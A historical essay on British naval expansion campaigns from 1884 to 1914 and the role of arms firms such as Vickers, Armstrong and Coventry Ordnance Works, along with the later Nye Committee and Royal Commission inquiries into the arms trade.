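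By then the Admiralty had been working on its own plan for five months. In July the board had proposed 65 ships, enough to fight France and Russia together without allies. O'Shea details both schemes and the Naval Defence Act, which the government introduced in March 1889.

| | Admiralty board, July 1888 | Beresford, December 1888 | Naval Defence Act, 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-class battleships | 8 | 4 | 8 |
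| Second-class battleships | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Cruisers | 37 | 40 | 42 |
| Torpedo vessels | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 65 | 70 | 70 |
| Cost | £18.6 million | just over £20 million | £21 million |

The programme put to Parliament included the battleships the board had proposed, plus five extra cruisers. Beresford later claimed credit for the programme, but Lord George Hamilton, the First Lord, rejected that claim in his memoirs. Hamilton has the better case on the battleships.

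But the campaign may have changed what the board was prepared to request. The estimates for 1888–89 had fallen by £700,000, and Hamilton had defended the cut. Sir Arthur Hood, the First Naval Lord, told a Commons committee that year that the navy needed six new cruisers by 1890. As late as July, Charles Hotham, a colleague on the board, told Hornby in a letter that Hood thought the navy strong enough. That same month Hood and Hotham both signed the plan for 65 ships. O'Shea suggests that public support had made the admirals bolder. They also feared losing money to the army, whose generals were warning of a French invasion. Hotham's letters to Hornby show that the board and the campaigners were in touch, so Beresford may well have known roughly what the Admiralty was planning when he chose his own figure.

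The summer manoeuvres helped win support for the July plan, though they came too late to explain it. A squadron playing the French broke through a British blockade, and its cruisers pretended to extort money from coastal towns. Three admirals who studied the exercise reported that a blockading fleet needed five battleships for every three inside the port, because some would always be away refuelling or under repair. They also recommended the two-power standard, which the government adopted with the Act.

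Britain did not usually put building programmes into law. The Conservatives did so because they wanted to stop a later Liberal government from quietly dropping the programme, much as Tirpitz would try to bind later Reichstags. But the British law covered only five years of building and did not provide for replacing ships, so supporters of further building would have to make their case again when it expired.

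Keeling thinks the officers succeeded because they posed as patriotic experts with no interest in party politics. He notes that few people from outside London came to their national defence meeting, which makes it hard to call the 1888 campaign a popular movement. The campaigners had won over part of the commercial elite, and ministers found it awkward to refuse protection to the taxpayers who were asking for it.

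### Gladstone's last defeat, 1893–94

Campaigners for more ships made no progress in the winter of 1892–93, with Gladstone and the Liberals back in power, because no minister would fight for their case. The First Lord, Earl Spencer, wanted to start building before the 1889 programme ended. Sir William Harcourt, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, counted twenty British battleships against ten French, leaving out the Russians, and thought even "the most alarmist Admiral" would struggle to get up a panic from those numbers. Spencer did not press the matter, and Britain planned only two battleships for the following year.

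The campaigners did better in 1893. In May, Hood, now retired and in the House of Lords, called for a new programme, although he had seemed content with much less in 1888. In June the battleship Victoria sank in the Mediterranean after colliding with another British ship, which drew wide press attention to the navy. In July, Beresford told the London Chamber of Commerce that France had one cruiser for every 30 merchant ships and Britain one for every 71. The chamber then appointed a committee to win businessmen's support for a larger navy, with three experts from the Royal United Service Institution, a society of officers. The informants were now mostly admirals and retired officers who signed what they wrote. They mainly demanded a navy stronger than the combined fleets of France and Russia, which had become allies.

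Spencer did not need the public to convince him. On 26 May he had written to Lord Rosebery, the foreign secretary, that by 1896 France and Russia together would be about equal to Britain. By 23 November Sir William White, the navy's chief designer, had a five-year, £25.5 million plan ready.

The plan split the Liberal Cabinet. Gladstone wrote in January 1894 that he would not give in to "the alarming aggression of the professional elements", but most of his colleagues were willing to, and he resigned at the start of March. The government went ahead with what O'Shea describes as the largest shipbuilding programme up to that time. Spencer funded the ships through the yearly estimates rather than another Act, which let him add the men and docks they would need and change the plan as he went along.

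Spencer complained to an admiral that January that people would credit the scare for whatever the government did, when he had been ready to act all along. His letter to Rosebery supports his claim. But he had lost to Harcourt a year earlier, when the public was quiet, and O'Shea is surely right that the agitation strengthened Spencer's position in Cabinet. So did the new alliance between France and Russia, which made it harder for Harcourt to defend his habit of ignoring Russian ships. The campaign probably contributed more to Spencer's victory over Gladstone than to the number of ships he wanted.

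### Did 1884 create a lasting alliance with the arms makers?

In *The Pursuit of Power* (1982), William McNeill dated a new relationship between the navy and private industry to 1884. Until then the state arsenal at Woolwich had made the navy's heavy guns. Officers like Fisher wanted better weapons than Woolwich was supplying, and private firms wanted the orders. Journalists could frighten voters into supporting the expense, and in a slump many of those voters needed the work. McNeill argued that each programme created pressure for another, because it enlarged the firms, which then needed more orders to keep busy, while new inventions gave officers new reasons to ask for more.

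He was right about the officers and journalists. Cesario (2016), in *The Admiralty, Popular Navalism, and the Journalist as Middleman, 1884-1914*, also starts with Stead's campaign and describes years of leaks and private deals. But the three partners in Cesario's account are serving officers, the press and politicians, not arms makers.

They also do not appear among Stead's known informants. Private shipyards certainly gained from his campaign. Under Northbrook's programme, they were to build almost half of the ironclads and many of the smaller vessels. In November 1884 several MPs urged the government to order ships at once, while prices were low and shipyard workers in the north needed jobs, but by then ministers had already accepted that they had to act.

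Most of the businessmen of 1888 wanted the navy's protection and did not sell it warships. The best known at Hornby's meeting was Thomas Sutherland, chairman of the P&O shipping line, who wanted merchant ships protected. An engineer there, E. H. Carbutt, asked what the navy had done with the money it got last time. In 1913 Francis Hirst, a Liberal critic of arms spending, blamed the scare of 1893 on a ring of manufacturers. O'Shea finds little evidence of such a ring, although White expected about £21.5 million of his £25.5 million to go to private industry.

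This evidence is not conclusive. O'Shea relies mainly on newspapers and on the papers of officers and politicians, where private lobbying by a gunmaker might leave no trace. McNeill's argument also doesn't depend on a conspiracy. If a scare started by officers brought work to private yards, the yards would have more to lose the next time orders ran out.

The word "lasting" is harder to justify. Two years after Stead's success, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Lord Randolph Churchill, was demanding cuts in the armed forces. His colleagues let him resign, but spending on shipbuilding still fell. In 1888 the campaigners had to find new allies and start again. Cesario thinks their partnership worked well until about 1906, when quarrels over party politics and Fisher's reforms began to break it up. McNeill seems right that officers, editors and contractors often wanted the same thing, but in the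 first ten years the officers did most of the organising and the firms mainly received the contracts.

### The Navy League

All three campaigns came before Britain had a navy league. The idea of a permanent body came from Spenser Wilkinson, a military journalist who wrote a series of articles for the *Pall Mall Gazette* in 1894. He wanted an association of voters to force the government to reorganise its defence planning, according to Thompson's introduction to the Navy League's archive (2023). Wilkinson helped to arrange the first formal meeting in January 1895 but soon fell out with the other members. According to Fleming's *The Imperial Maritime League* (2016), they could not agree on whether the League should pass judgement on the Admiralty's decisions at all.

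The Navy League settled on a milder approach. Its published aims were to teach people how far Britain depended on imports, present naval spending as insurance and recruit supporters from every class. It also wanted to keep the navy out of party politics. The League published a journal, sent out lecturers and promoted a yearly celebration of Trafalgar Day. From 1898 it distributed a wall map of the Empire that marked naval bases and famous battles. In 1899 it set up a naval brigade for boys at the suggestion of Arnold-Forster, who had gone to Stead in 1884. The League had 14,000 members by 1901.

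Keeping out of party politics had advantages. By June 1908 the League announced that 75 MPs had joined, including Liberals, some of whom would have left if it had openly attacked a Liberal government. The League's leaders also had friends among the admirals. When they did comment on naval policy they usually got into trouble for it, and they learned to stick to education. Sir Frederick Pollock, a member of the executive committee, thought they would lose little by keeping quiet, writing in 1907 that "our formal opinion carries next to no weight".

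That makes it hard to credit the League with any ships in its first dozen years. It may have made voters more willing to pay for the navy, but government spending had reached a peacetime record before the League first met.

### The quarrel over Fisher

Two events made this caution hard to maintain. Fisher, who became First Sea Lord in 1904, brought squadrons home from distant seas and scrapped old ships. Then the Liberals took office at the end of 1905 and reduced the building programme. Some members thought the League existed for such an emergency. The loudest were Harold Wyatt, who had toured the Empire as the League's lecturer, and the barrister Lionel Horton-Smith. From November 1906 they pressed the executive committee to campaign against Fisher, but it refused.

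The rebels took the dispute to the members and lost by 44 votes to 27 at the annual meeting in May 1907. They forced a special meeting in July, where those present backed them by 87 to 73. But absent members could vote by proxy, and the final count went against the rebels by 897 to 559. Fleming concludes that they spoke for a narrow majority of the leading activists but not for the membership at large. On 27 January 1908 they announced their own organisation, the Imperial Maritime League.

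The new league had some famous members, including Rudyard Kipling and Arthur Conan Doyle, but not many others. In the British Library's *Scaremonger or Patriot?* (2015), written for general readers, Fleming says that over a thousand people left the Navy League with Wyatt and Horton-Smith. But in his longer study he estimates that the new league had perhaps 900 members in its first year, based on subscriptions of about £777. Membership seems to have doubled by 1911 and then fallen to 1,460 by July 1914. The league also recruited a "general council" of admirals, peers and other notables, which had 966 names at its peak, so critics joked that the council was the whole membership.

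Wyatt and Horton-Smith spent their money on agitation and expected this to attract members. In 1912 they had about a dozen branches, all but two of them in London, so they could offer few of the entertainments and outings that drew people into other patriotic leagues. They were also fiercely partisan and told electors to vote against the Liberals. This ruled out Liberal support but did not win over the Conservatives, because most Conservative MPs who cared about the navy preferred the older league. Their tone also hurt them, and in 1913 a naval magazine called the founders "two well-meaning enthusiasts whose enthusiasm runs into hysteria".

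Their 1910 plan for a £100 million defence loan failed. Even Beresford disowned it and asked for £60 million instead. They had more success on an issue unrelated to the number of battleships, the Declaration of London, a 1909 international agreement on the rules of war at sea. They claimed that it would let an enemy cut off Britain's food, and they gathered support from chambers of commerce, shipping firms and several hundred admirals and generals. The House of Lords rejected the related bill in December 1911 by 145 votes to 53. This was a real achievement for so small a body, although many others had also opposed the bill.

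Fleming thinks the new league mattered mainly because it embarrassed the old one. At the end of 1908 the Navy League, which had refused for two years to attack the government, called on the leader of the opposition to challenge the government's naval policy. It gave MPs a larger say in its affairs and tried to recruit working-class and lower-middle-class members. In the January 1910 election it told voters to choose between being a "patriot" and a "traitor". It also adopted some of its rival's fundraising methods and, eventually, its complaints about the Declaration. This left Wyatt and Horton-Smith without a reason for a separate league, and both resigned as the new league's secretaries in 1913.

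The rivalry probably wasn't the only cause, since growing alarm about Germany in late 1908 would have pushed the Navy League towards a harder line anyway. But several of the League's changes came soon after something its newer rival had done, and in 1909 its allies in Parliament worried openly that the rival was gaining at its expense.

### Two leagues compared

The British league was much smaller than the German one. It had 14,000 members in 1901, when the German league had many times that number, even without counting those who belonged through clubs. The British league grew a good deal after 1908, but Fleming still describes British patriotic leagues as relatively small compared with the German ones.

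The British leagues had less money than the German league and could do less with it. In 1900 the German league, with some government help, handed out millions of books and pamphlets. In 1907 the British rebels complained that the Navy League had only one official lecturer, who mostly talked to schoolchildren. The rebels had an interest in making the Navy League look weak, but nobody could have made the same complaint about the German league. The Imperial Maritime League depended on subscriptions and appeals, and it spent £6,186 between July 1910 and the end of 1911.

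The German league began as a front for Tirpitz's ministry, while no government department ran the British one. Yet for most of the period before 1908, the British league was the more obedient of the two. Its committee in London refused to criticise Fisher, while August Keim and his radicals in the German league were attacking Tirpitz's programme.

The radicals in both the British and German leagues lost their fight. Wyatt and Horton-Smith lost a members' vote in July 1907, whereas Tirpitz forced out Keim's group in January 1908 and brought the German league back under control. The Admiralty had no such power over a private association, so the British rebels could leave and start a new league. By the end of 1908, two British leagues were competing to denounce the Liberal government.

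## How did Vickers and other private firms win naval orders, and what did later inquiries find?

Officers and journalists, rather than arms makers, led the campaigns for a larger British navy between 1884 and 1894. But the programmes that followed gave private firms a great deal of work, and by 1914 British socialists were accusing an international "ring" of arms firms of stirring up war scares to get more. The firms did lobby, but mostly against each other, according to the surviving records.

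### The approved list

A firm could bid for naval work only if it was on an official list of contractors. The War Office's contracts department invited tenders for guns and ammunition for both the navy and the army, and usually chose the firms that offered the lowest price and quickest delivery. *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex* (Lloyd-Jones and Lewis, 2011) quotes the director of army contracts, who thought that competition for a limited order kept prices reasonable. After 1909 the Admiralty placed its own orders.

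Private firms also had to share the work with the state's ordnance factories, such as the one at Woolwich. The table gives the value of the navy's orders for guns and munitions, excluding hulls. The last row gives a range because Lloyd-Jones and Lewis have a slightly higher figure than Corker's *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930* (2016).

| Year | State factories, £ million | Private firms, £ million | Private firms' share |
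|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1900 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 42% |
| 1903–04 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 1907–08 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 1909–10 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 1911–12 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 64% |
| 1913–14 | 1.5 | 4.8–5.2 | 76–78% |

The state factories had steady work throughout. Private firms received about 95 per cent of the increase after 1909–10, but they had borne most of the earlier fall. Trevor Dawson complained that Vickers had enlarged its works for the South African War of 1899–1902 and then received "practically no further orders from the government". McNeill was right that a burst of spending could leave firms with idle plant and a strong interest in the next burst.

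The government could also punish a supplier by removing it from the list. In November 1906 the chief inspector at Woolwich passed on allegations about the quality of goods from one of Cammell Laird's Sheffield works. After an investigation, the War Office struck the company off its list in September 1907, and the Admiralty followed in October. They demanded a new chairman, the removal of the managing directors responsible for the works and the prosecution of those involved. The chairman and two managing directors resigned.

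The new chairman asked for a quick return to the lists, because foreign governments would not buy from a firm that its own government had rejected. Both departments restored Cammell in April 1908, but the firm lost £152,133 that year and paid no ordinary dividend until 1913. Corker doubts that ministers would have let it collapse, since so few companies could make heavy armaments.

### Two gunmakers and a challenger

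The navy bought most of its privately made heavy guns from Vickers and Armstrong Whitworth. The two firms began to share gun designs in 1902. In 1903 the Admiralty agreed to limit its orders for naval guns to them as long as no competitor made anything better. According to Corker, they then tried to make the Admiralty order guns and armour as a package, which would have shut out steelmakers that made only armour.

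Two of those steelmakers, John Brown and Cammell, decided to make guns as well. In 1905 they joined with the Fairfield shipyard to form the Coventry Ordnance Works, which aimed to produce enough guns and mountings for one battleship a year. In 1906 the Admiralty still wanted to keep its gun orders for Vickers and Armstrong, but the War Office's contracts department objected. The Treasury settled the dispute by ruling that Coventry should have the chance to tender for guns of every size.

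Coventry had permission to tender but won no orders for heavy mountings until 1909. In January of that year its directors complained that they had missed an Italian contract because their own government had not bought from them. Coventry had a stronger reason than its rivals to want a larger naval programme, since the Admiralty was most likely to turn to a third supplier when the first two had no spare capacity. Its managing director, H. H. Mulliner, had been warning the Admiralty about Krupp since 1906.

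Coventry's naval work in hand grew from about £83,000 in November 1908 to more than £1.1 million in January 1912. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis find that the firm still lost money every year from 1908 to 1911, £390,900 in all. Managers could not produce the goods efficiently, and they could not blame a shortage of work, because by November 1910 government orders were keeping the factory close to full capacity.

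### What the armour makers earned

Vickers, Armstrong, John Brown, Cammell and Beardmore, a Glasgow firm half owned by Vickers, all made armour. The Admiralty first ordered a sample plate, fired at it, and ordered the rest only if the sample held. It paid 45 per cent of the price once a plate had reached the right thickness and passed chemical and other checks, another 45 per cent when the maker had hardened and finished it, and the last 10 per cent when the shipbuilder had received it and the Admiralty had approved it.

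In 1912, as part of an Admiralty investigation into costs, an accountant calculated how much John Brown earned per ton. Corker gives the results.

| Year | Average price per ton | Cost per ton | Profit per ton | Profit as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–07 | £103 | £85 | £18 | 17% |
| 1907–08 | £114 | £94 | £20 | 18% |
| 1908–09 | £107 | £86 | £21 | 20% |
| 1909–10 | £103 | £82 | £21 | 20% |
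| 1910–11 | £101 | £70 | £31 | 31% |

The accountant also worked for other armour makers. He told John Brown, apologetically, that its figures would probably show the lowest cost and the highest profit. According to its accounts, Cammell made a profit of 33 to 38 per cent of sales on armour between 1911 and 1913, compared with 8 to 10 per cent on civilian work at the same site.

Lloyd-Jones and Lewis conclude that the close relations between firms and the Admiralty did not lead to profiteering. For armour, that is hard to accept without qualification. The best defence of armour prices is that expensive plant stood idle for long periods, so high margins in good years had to pay for the bad ones. John Brown took armour orders worth £766,545 in 1906 but only £8,237 in 1907, and 71 per cent of its armour orders for 1913 came in a single month. Its ordinary dividend also reached 20 per cent during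 the South African War but was mostly 7.5 per cent in the dreadnought years.

Several agreements reduced competition between the makers. In 1900 Vickers, Cammell and John Brown set up the Harvey United Steel Company to manage the British patents for the best kinds of armour. Arming All Sides' *Brothers in Arms?*, published by a group that campaigns against the arms trade, describes the company as an international trust. The three firms and Armstrong also formed a syndicate to buy nickel, which the new armour required.

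Vickers and Armstrong cooperated more closely on foreign orders. Whichever firm won an order paid the other 2 to 3 per cent of the hull's cost and £6 to £10 per ton of armour. Vickers explained in a confidential report that competition between them would otherwise "reduce profits to vanishing point". In 1906 the two firms made a worldwide market-sharing agreement. These arrangements are good evidence that the firms restrained competition for patents, materials and exports, but they do not prove that the five armour makers fixed the price they charged the Admiralty. A newcomer without the patents would still have found it hard to undercut them.

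### Admirals on the board

The Admiralty specified and inspected what it bought, so firms valued people with inside knowledge of it. Dawson had been a naval officer and had worked at Woolwich before he joined Vickers in 1896. Armstrong recruited Admiral Sir Charles Ottley, a former head of naval intelligence, in 1913. Coventry Ordnance Works hired Reginald Bacon as managing director in 1909. Bacon had helped design HMS Dreadnought and commanded her, and since 1907 he had been Director of Naval Ordnance, the officer in charge of the navy's guns. Admiral Fisher complained to McKenna that it was "very unpleasant our officers being seduced".

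Coventry's owners expected Bacon to use his contacts. In November 1909 Charles Ellis, who represented John Brown on the board, complained that the Admiralty had drawings for 12-inch gun mountings and had shown no sign of approving them. He was sure Bacon would raise the matter in person. Within a month the Admiralty had approved several of them. It might have done so anyway, but the directors clearly thought they were paying for access. The government had decided on that year's battleships months earlier, so Bacon could affect only how quickly Coventry took part.

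Hadfields of Sheffield, which made armour-piercing projectiles, recruited an admiral and a general, Sir Henry Brackenbury, who had run the War Office's ordnance department. Brackenbury told shareholders that he had learned behind the War Office's "shield" that no manufacturer was better at attacking it than their chairman, Robert Hadfield. In 1912 Hadfield moved to a house a short walk from Whitehall and had all government orders sent there.

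Corker finds that the Sheffield companies with more former officials on their boards received more orders. Hadfields took about half of the navy's projectile orders from 1905 until the war, helped by an arrangement that guaranteed it a minimum share. In February 1912 it won an order for 2,400 projectiles worth £107,000, while its neighbour Thomas Firth got an order for only 800, worth £39,000. Hadfields' lower average price, about £45 per projectile compared with Firth's £49, could explain some of its success, although the two orders may have contained a different mix of types.

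Connections also look less decisive in a wider comparison. The economic historians Pollard and Robertson counted directors and important shareholders with links to Parliament, the civil service or the armed forces, and found 18 in the group of companies around John Brown, Cammell and Coventry, 11 at Vickers and Beardmore, and 10 at Armstrong. The John Brown group had the most, yet it was struggling to break into naval work. It may have brought in well-connected people because it lacked its rivals' long relationship with the Admiralty.

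A personal appeal could achieve little when there was no work to give out, as Beardmore found. In 1906 the Admiralty asked the firm to quote only for the hulls of new battleships. One of its directors, the Marquess of Graham, wrote privately to the First Lord that Beardmore had invested an enormous amount of capital in its new shipyard. The Admiralty then let the firm quote for engines too, but it won no contracts for engines or heavy guns until naval orders rose after 1909.

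### Was the Admiralty a dominant buyer?

Lloyd-Jones and Lewis call this system a "naval industrial complex", meaning a small group of firms that worked closely with one another and with the Admiralty. They deny that the state, as the only buyer, could dictate terms. Drawing on the economist J. K. Galbraith, they argue that the firms built up "countervailing powers" through shared knowledge, alliances and recruits from the services. In 1905, for example, the contracts director reported that new gun designs had come from "considerable collaboration" between Vickers, Armstrong and the department.

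Corker also describes a naval-industrial complex, but he calls the state a monopsonist (a sole buyer) and argues that it had more power than the firms. His main evidence is how the government treated Cammell. He also says the government did not treat all suppliers alike. Vickers and Armstrong were best placed in guns and armour, and Hadfields in projectiles, while John Brown, Cammell and Firth competed for the rest.

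The disagreement depends partly on whether one looks at a single firm or at all of them. The Admiralty could ruin Cammell by refusing to buy from it, but it could not have built a modern fleet without Vickers, Armstrong and the armour makers. It also had less bargaining power over British firms than Tirpitz's ministry had over German shipyards, which were short of work and bid below cost. British firms had full order books after 1909, and the Admiralty worried more about getting ships than about finding enough competing bidders.

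By 1914 Parliament had approved 35 dreadnoughts since the 1906–07 programme, and builders had delivered 21. Some of this gap was ordinary building time, about 27 months per ship in British yards. But in June 1912 Rear Admiral Ernest Troubridge, the chief of the Admiralty's war staff, warned that the country could not also complete the ships required for a strong Mediterranean fleet, mainly because it could not make enough gun mountings. He thought that either the yards would have to work exclusively for Britain or the navy would have to acquire ships they were building for foreign powers.

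These shortages strengthened the firms' position after the government had decided to build more ships, so they cannot explain that decision. They made the business very profitable for the leading firms. Between 1908 and 1913, net profits trebled at Vickers and doubled at Armstrong. Armaments brought in 89 to 98 per cent of the profits of Vickers's main Sheffield works between 1909 and 1914, so any long pause in building would have been expensive.

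*The Economist* warned in January 1911 that officials and contractors were taking control of naval spending from ministers. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis take this as support for their account. The warning is good evidence that people at the time were worried, but it does not name any ship that the contractors persuaded the government to buy. The firms' own records mostly concern which company should make a gun or plate that the navy already wanted.

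### A battleship for the Ottoman navy

Foreign orders kept expensive plant busy when the Admiralty was buying little, and the British government seldom objected. In April 1914 Thomas Macnamara, the Admiralty's spokesman in the Commons, said the department did not interfere when contractors built to their own designs for foreign powers. British firms could therefore arm both sides of a dispute that did not involve Britain, and they came close to doing so in the Aegean.

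In February 1910 Vickers, Armstrong and John Brown signed an agreement to share the work on a battleship for the Ottoman Empire, the Reshadieh. Greece, the Ottomans' rival at sea, had recently bought a powerful armoured cruiser from an Italian yard. Competition for the Ottoman order was so fierce that Vickers offered to build the hull and engines at cost. John Brown, which was to supply a third of the armour, wrote in a confidential memorandum that the contract was "a very bad one both for ship and armament".

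The figures in Corker show that John Brown was to get a poor price for its armour. It was to receive £123,650 for 1,437 tons, or about £86 a ton, when the Admiralty was paying about £101 and a Spanish company that the three British firms had helped to set up had agreed to pay £120. In 1912 Ellis asked for part of the ammunition order for Firth, in which John Brown held a controlling interest. Vickers replied that it and Armstrong were dividing the guns and ammunition between themselves.

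The firms accepted poor terms because they hoped for more work. The Ottomans were asking about three more battleships, a floating dock and the rebuilding of the arsenal at Constantinople. John Brown's directors also believed their partners cared more about guns than about hulls, because competition drove the price of a hull down almost to cost. A cheap hull could bring an order for guns, followed by orders for shells.

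Greece responded to the Ottoman programme in 1912 by ordering a large warship from the Vulcan yard in Hamburg, with guns from the American firm Bethlehem Steel. At the end of 1913 the Ottomans bought a second dreadnought, which Armstrong was building for Brazil. Greece then bought two old battleships from the United States. Each government was responding to the other, and after the Balkan Wars they also disputed the ownership of several islands. The shipbuilders made it cheaper for a poor state to join the race by selling at or near cost, but they did not create the dispute.

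They were also ready to sell to the Ottomans' enemies. In November 1913, while John Brown was still making armour for the Reshadieh, Coventry and its allied firms agreed to work together on naval and military proposals in Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Brazil, but they won no orders. Greece and Bulgaria had both been at war with the Ottomans a year earlier.

The two dreadnoughts never joined the Ottoman fleet because the British government seized them for the Royal Navy in August 1914, much as Troubridge had suggested two years before. Exports had used up scarce building capacity in peacetime, but they also gave Britain a small reserve of ships that Parliament did not have to order.

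### Newbold's charge against Armstrong

In *How Europe Armed for War* (1916), the British socialist J. T. Walton Newbold argued that arms firms had long used foreign sales to create demand at home. His best example was Armstrong, which built a fast cruiser, the *Esmeralda*, for Chile in the 1880s. The firm's founder, Sir William Armstrong, then announced indignantly that no British warship could catch her, escape from her or fight her successfully, and warned of the danger to British trade. According to Newbold, the Admiralty "soon took the gentle hint" and bought guns and mountings from the firm for improved ships of the same kind.

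Armstrong next built a better cruiser for Italy, and South American states and Japan wanted ships like it. Argentina and Chile were arming against each other, and at one time their cruisers stood side by side in the Elswick yard. Newbold also noted that Armstrong and his rival Sir Joseph Whitworth, who both made guns but not armour, had agreed that armour was a waste of money. After their companies merged, the new firm built a large armour plant.

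Newbold said that nearly all his material came from pre-war sources sympathetic to the existing order, including trade journals and company reports. These sources are good evidence of what Armstrong sold and said in public, but weaker evidence of why the Admiralty bought, because naval officers had their own reasons to want fast cruisers and were loudly demanding them in the same decade.

Newbold's wider theory was that the state existed to serve the propertied classes, so ministers would protect industry's interests whether or not anyone lobbied them. Like Kehr's claim about German leaders, this is very hard to disprove, because even a minister who refused a firm an order could be serving those classes in some other way.

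### Snowden and the shareholders

On 18 March 1914, during the Commons debate on the naval estimates, the Labour MP Philip Snowden attacked the arms firms. He said that nobody could throw a stone at the benches opposite without hitting a shareholder in one of these firms. When the government's supporters laughed, he reminded them that the shareholders were not all Unionists (the Conservatives and their allies), and added that bishops were well represented too. *The British Navy*, a press cable sent from London the next day, reported his more serious accusation that an international ring of firms, run largely with British capital, organised war scares at home and abroad.

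The shareholdings are the stronger part of Snowden's case. Companies kept lists of their shareholders, and he read out names. He said that one senior member held Vickers debentures and was a trustee for holders of Cammell's. A debenture is a fixed-interest loan to a company, so its owner wants the firm to survive but is not paid more when orders increase. An ordinary shareholder has more to gain from a new battleship.

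Neither kind of holding shows that a member changed his vote. Most Conservatives wanted a larger navy anyway, and Liberal shareholders belonged to a party whose government had cut its building programme in 1906. Snowden offered no better evidence, such as a comparison between members of the same party who did and did not own arms shares, or a letter in which a shareholder pressed a minister for ships. The Cabinet also settled the number of battleships before the Commons voted, so private members did not choose it.

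Later accounts sometimes overstate the connections. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* calls Arthur Balfour, the Conservative leader, an important shareholder in the Coventry Ordnance Works. But John Brown, Cammell and Fairfield owned all of Coventry's shares, so Balfour could at most have held shares in one of those companies. Arming All Sides also says Ottley had worked for Armstrong before the 1909 scare, but he joined the firm four years after it.

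Samuel Roberts, a Conservative MP on Cammell's board, asked the government six questions in five weeks in 1909 about when Coventry would receive orders for gun mountings. Corker takes the count from Philip Noel-Baker, who later campaigned against the private arms trade. Roberts was plainly using his seat to help his company, but the Admiralty already wanted a third maker of mountings, so his questions may have made little difference.

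### William Shearer at Geneva

The best-documented attempt by shipbuilders to influence a naval negotiation came after the war. Britain, the United States and Japan had limited capital ships at Washington in 1922, and in 1927 they met at Geneva but failed to agree on limits for cruisers and smaller warships. During the conference, William B. Shearer, an American publicist, supplied journalists and naval officers with arguments against concessions to Britain.

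In 1929 Shearer sued three American shipbuilding companies for about $250,000 that he said they still owed him. They had already paid him roughly $50,000. Time reported that three senators then held hearings on whether he had broken up the conference and whether the shipbuilders had paid him to do it. The companies said they had hired him only as an observer.

The payments prove that shipbuilders with an interest in new cruisers financed Shearer while he worked against an agreement, but not that he prevented one. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones with heavier guns, and neither government would give way. Shearer boasted of his success, but he was suing for his fee and had reason to exaggerate.

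### The Nye Committee

Shearer's story helped revive the accusations that critics had made against arms firms before 1914. Many Americans had also come to regret their country's part in the First World War and, as Boston Public Library's *Historic Congressional Committee Hearings and Reports* notes, were suspicious of financiers and "merchants of death". In 1934 the Senate set up a special committee under Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota. By February 1936 it had held 93 hearings and heard more than 200 witnesses, according to Wikipedia's *Nye Committee*.

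The Nye Committee could seize company letters, which gave it much better evidence than Snowden had. It examined bidding for naval shipbuilding contracts, and the hearings in its *Munitions Industry* (1935) revisited Shearer's activities and covered Bethlehem's wartime profits. In its last month of hearings, the committee also took up the Navy League of the United States.

The Nye Committee's findings were more moderate than its reputation. Its *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) stated that almost no American munitions company made only military goods. Many of the largest suppliers, such as General Electric and General Motors, sold mainly to civilians and so depended on arms far less than Vickers's Sheffield works had. The senators found that companies had persuaded American officials to help them sell weapons abroad. They thought it dangerous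 to leave such firms free to frighten governments into arming, but did not conclude that arms makers had started wars by themselves.

The members agreed on the findings but not on the remedy. The majority wanted the government to own enough plant to build all its warships and make its own armour, projectiles and gun forgings. The minority thought strict regulation would work better than public ownership in all but a few cases. Congress did not nationalise the industry. Public ownership would have removed shareholders' interest in a larger fleet, but state dockyards also have managers, workers and local politicians who want orders.

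### The British Royal Commission

The American hearings increased the pressure for a British inquiry. A Royal Commission sat from 1935 to 1936 to consider whether the government should ban the private manufacture and sale of arms and make them only in state factories. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014) points out that the Commission, unlike the Nye Committee, could not put witnesses on oath or force them to appear. It had to rely on what firms and officials chose to tell it. Scandals that the Americans had uncovered became a central part of its work.

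Some of the strongest evidence against private manufacture concerned firms' failure to deliver rather than their lobbying. Christopher Addison, a wartime Minister of Munitions, told the commission that until May 1915 only the state arsenal at Woolwich had delivered what it promised. *Arms Inquiry*, a cable about his testimony, reported that he called private manufacture in the first nine months of the war a "tragic and perilous failure".

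In their defence, the firms could point to a steep fall in orders after the South African War. Sir Robert Hadfield told his shareholders in 1915 that the government had treated private contractors "shabbily". The work the firms did get before 1914 was increasingly naval. David Lloyd George, the first Minister of Munitions, estimated that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the engineers on munitions work before the war had been making ordnance for the navy. Because the industry had developed around battleships, it could not quickly produce shells for an army in France.

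The commission accepted part of the critics' case. An MP who quoted its report said that it described the arms industry as virtually a public service, because only governments bought its products, and as virtually a monopoly (Hansard, 1937). But the minister Sir Thomas Inskip told the Commons that the commission had advised against a state monopoly (Hansard, 1936). By then Britain was rearming and needed the private firms' capacity. In July 1937 Noel-Baker said the commission had also recommended that the state take over arms production in wartime and abolish private profit from it, and he asked whether the government had yet decided to accept this. Inskip said it had not.

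## What caused the British naval scare of 1909?

The British naval scare of 1909 began with two contracts in German shipyards. H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the government about Germany several times, and his firm badly needed orders, but most of what the Admiralty knew about the contracts came from other people. Critics of the arms trade believed that Mulliner had invented a German threat to sell gun mountings, and had so panicked Britain into providing for eight dreadnoughts in one year. His case came before the Royal Commission of 1935–36.

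### Two ships promised early

The Imperial Naval Office promised the first contract, for the future battleship Oldenburg, to Schichau in the autumn of 1908, when the Danzig yard was facing mass dismissals. The ship belonged to the 1909–10 programme, and the yard should not have received the contract before 1 April 1909. Schichau immediately started preparing to lay the keel so that it could keep its men. The office also promised the same programme's battle cruiser, the future Goeben, to Blohm & Voss of Hamburg, which had just gone a year without a merchant ship order.

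At the end of March 1909, with Britain in uproar, Tirpitz admitted in the Reichstag that he had made both promises. By Seligmann's account, he said he had made them to get a better price. The yards knew they would receive nothing until the Reichstag had approved the money, and if they began work early, they did so on their own initiative. He expected the ships 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909.

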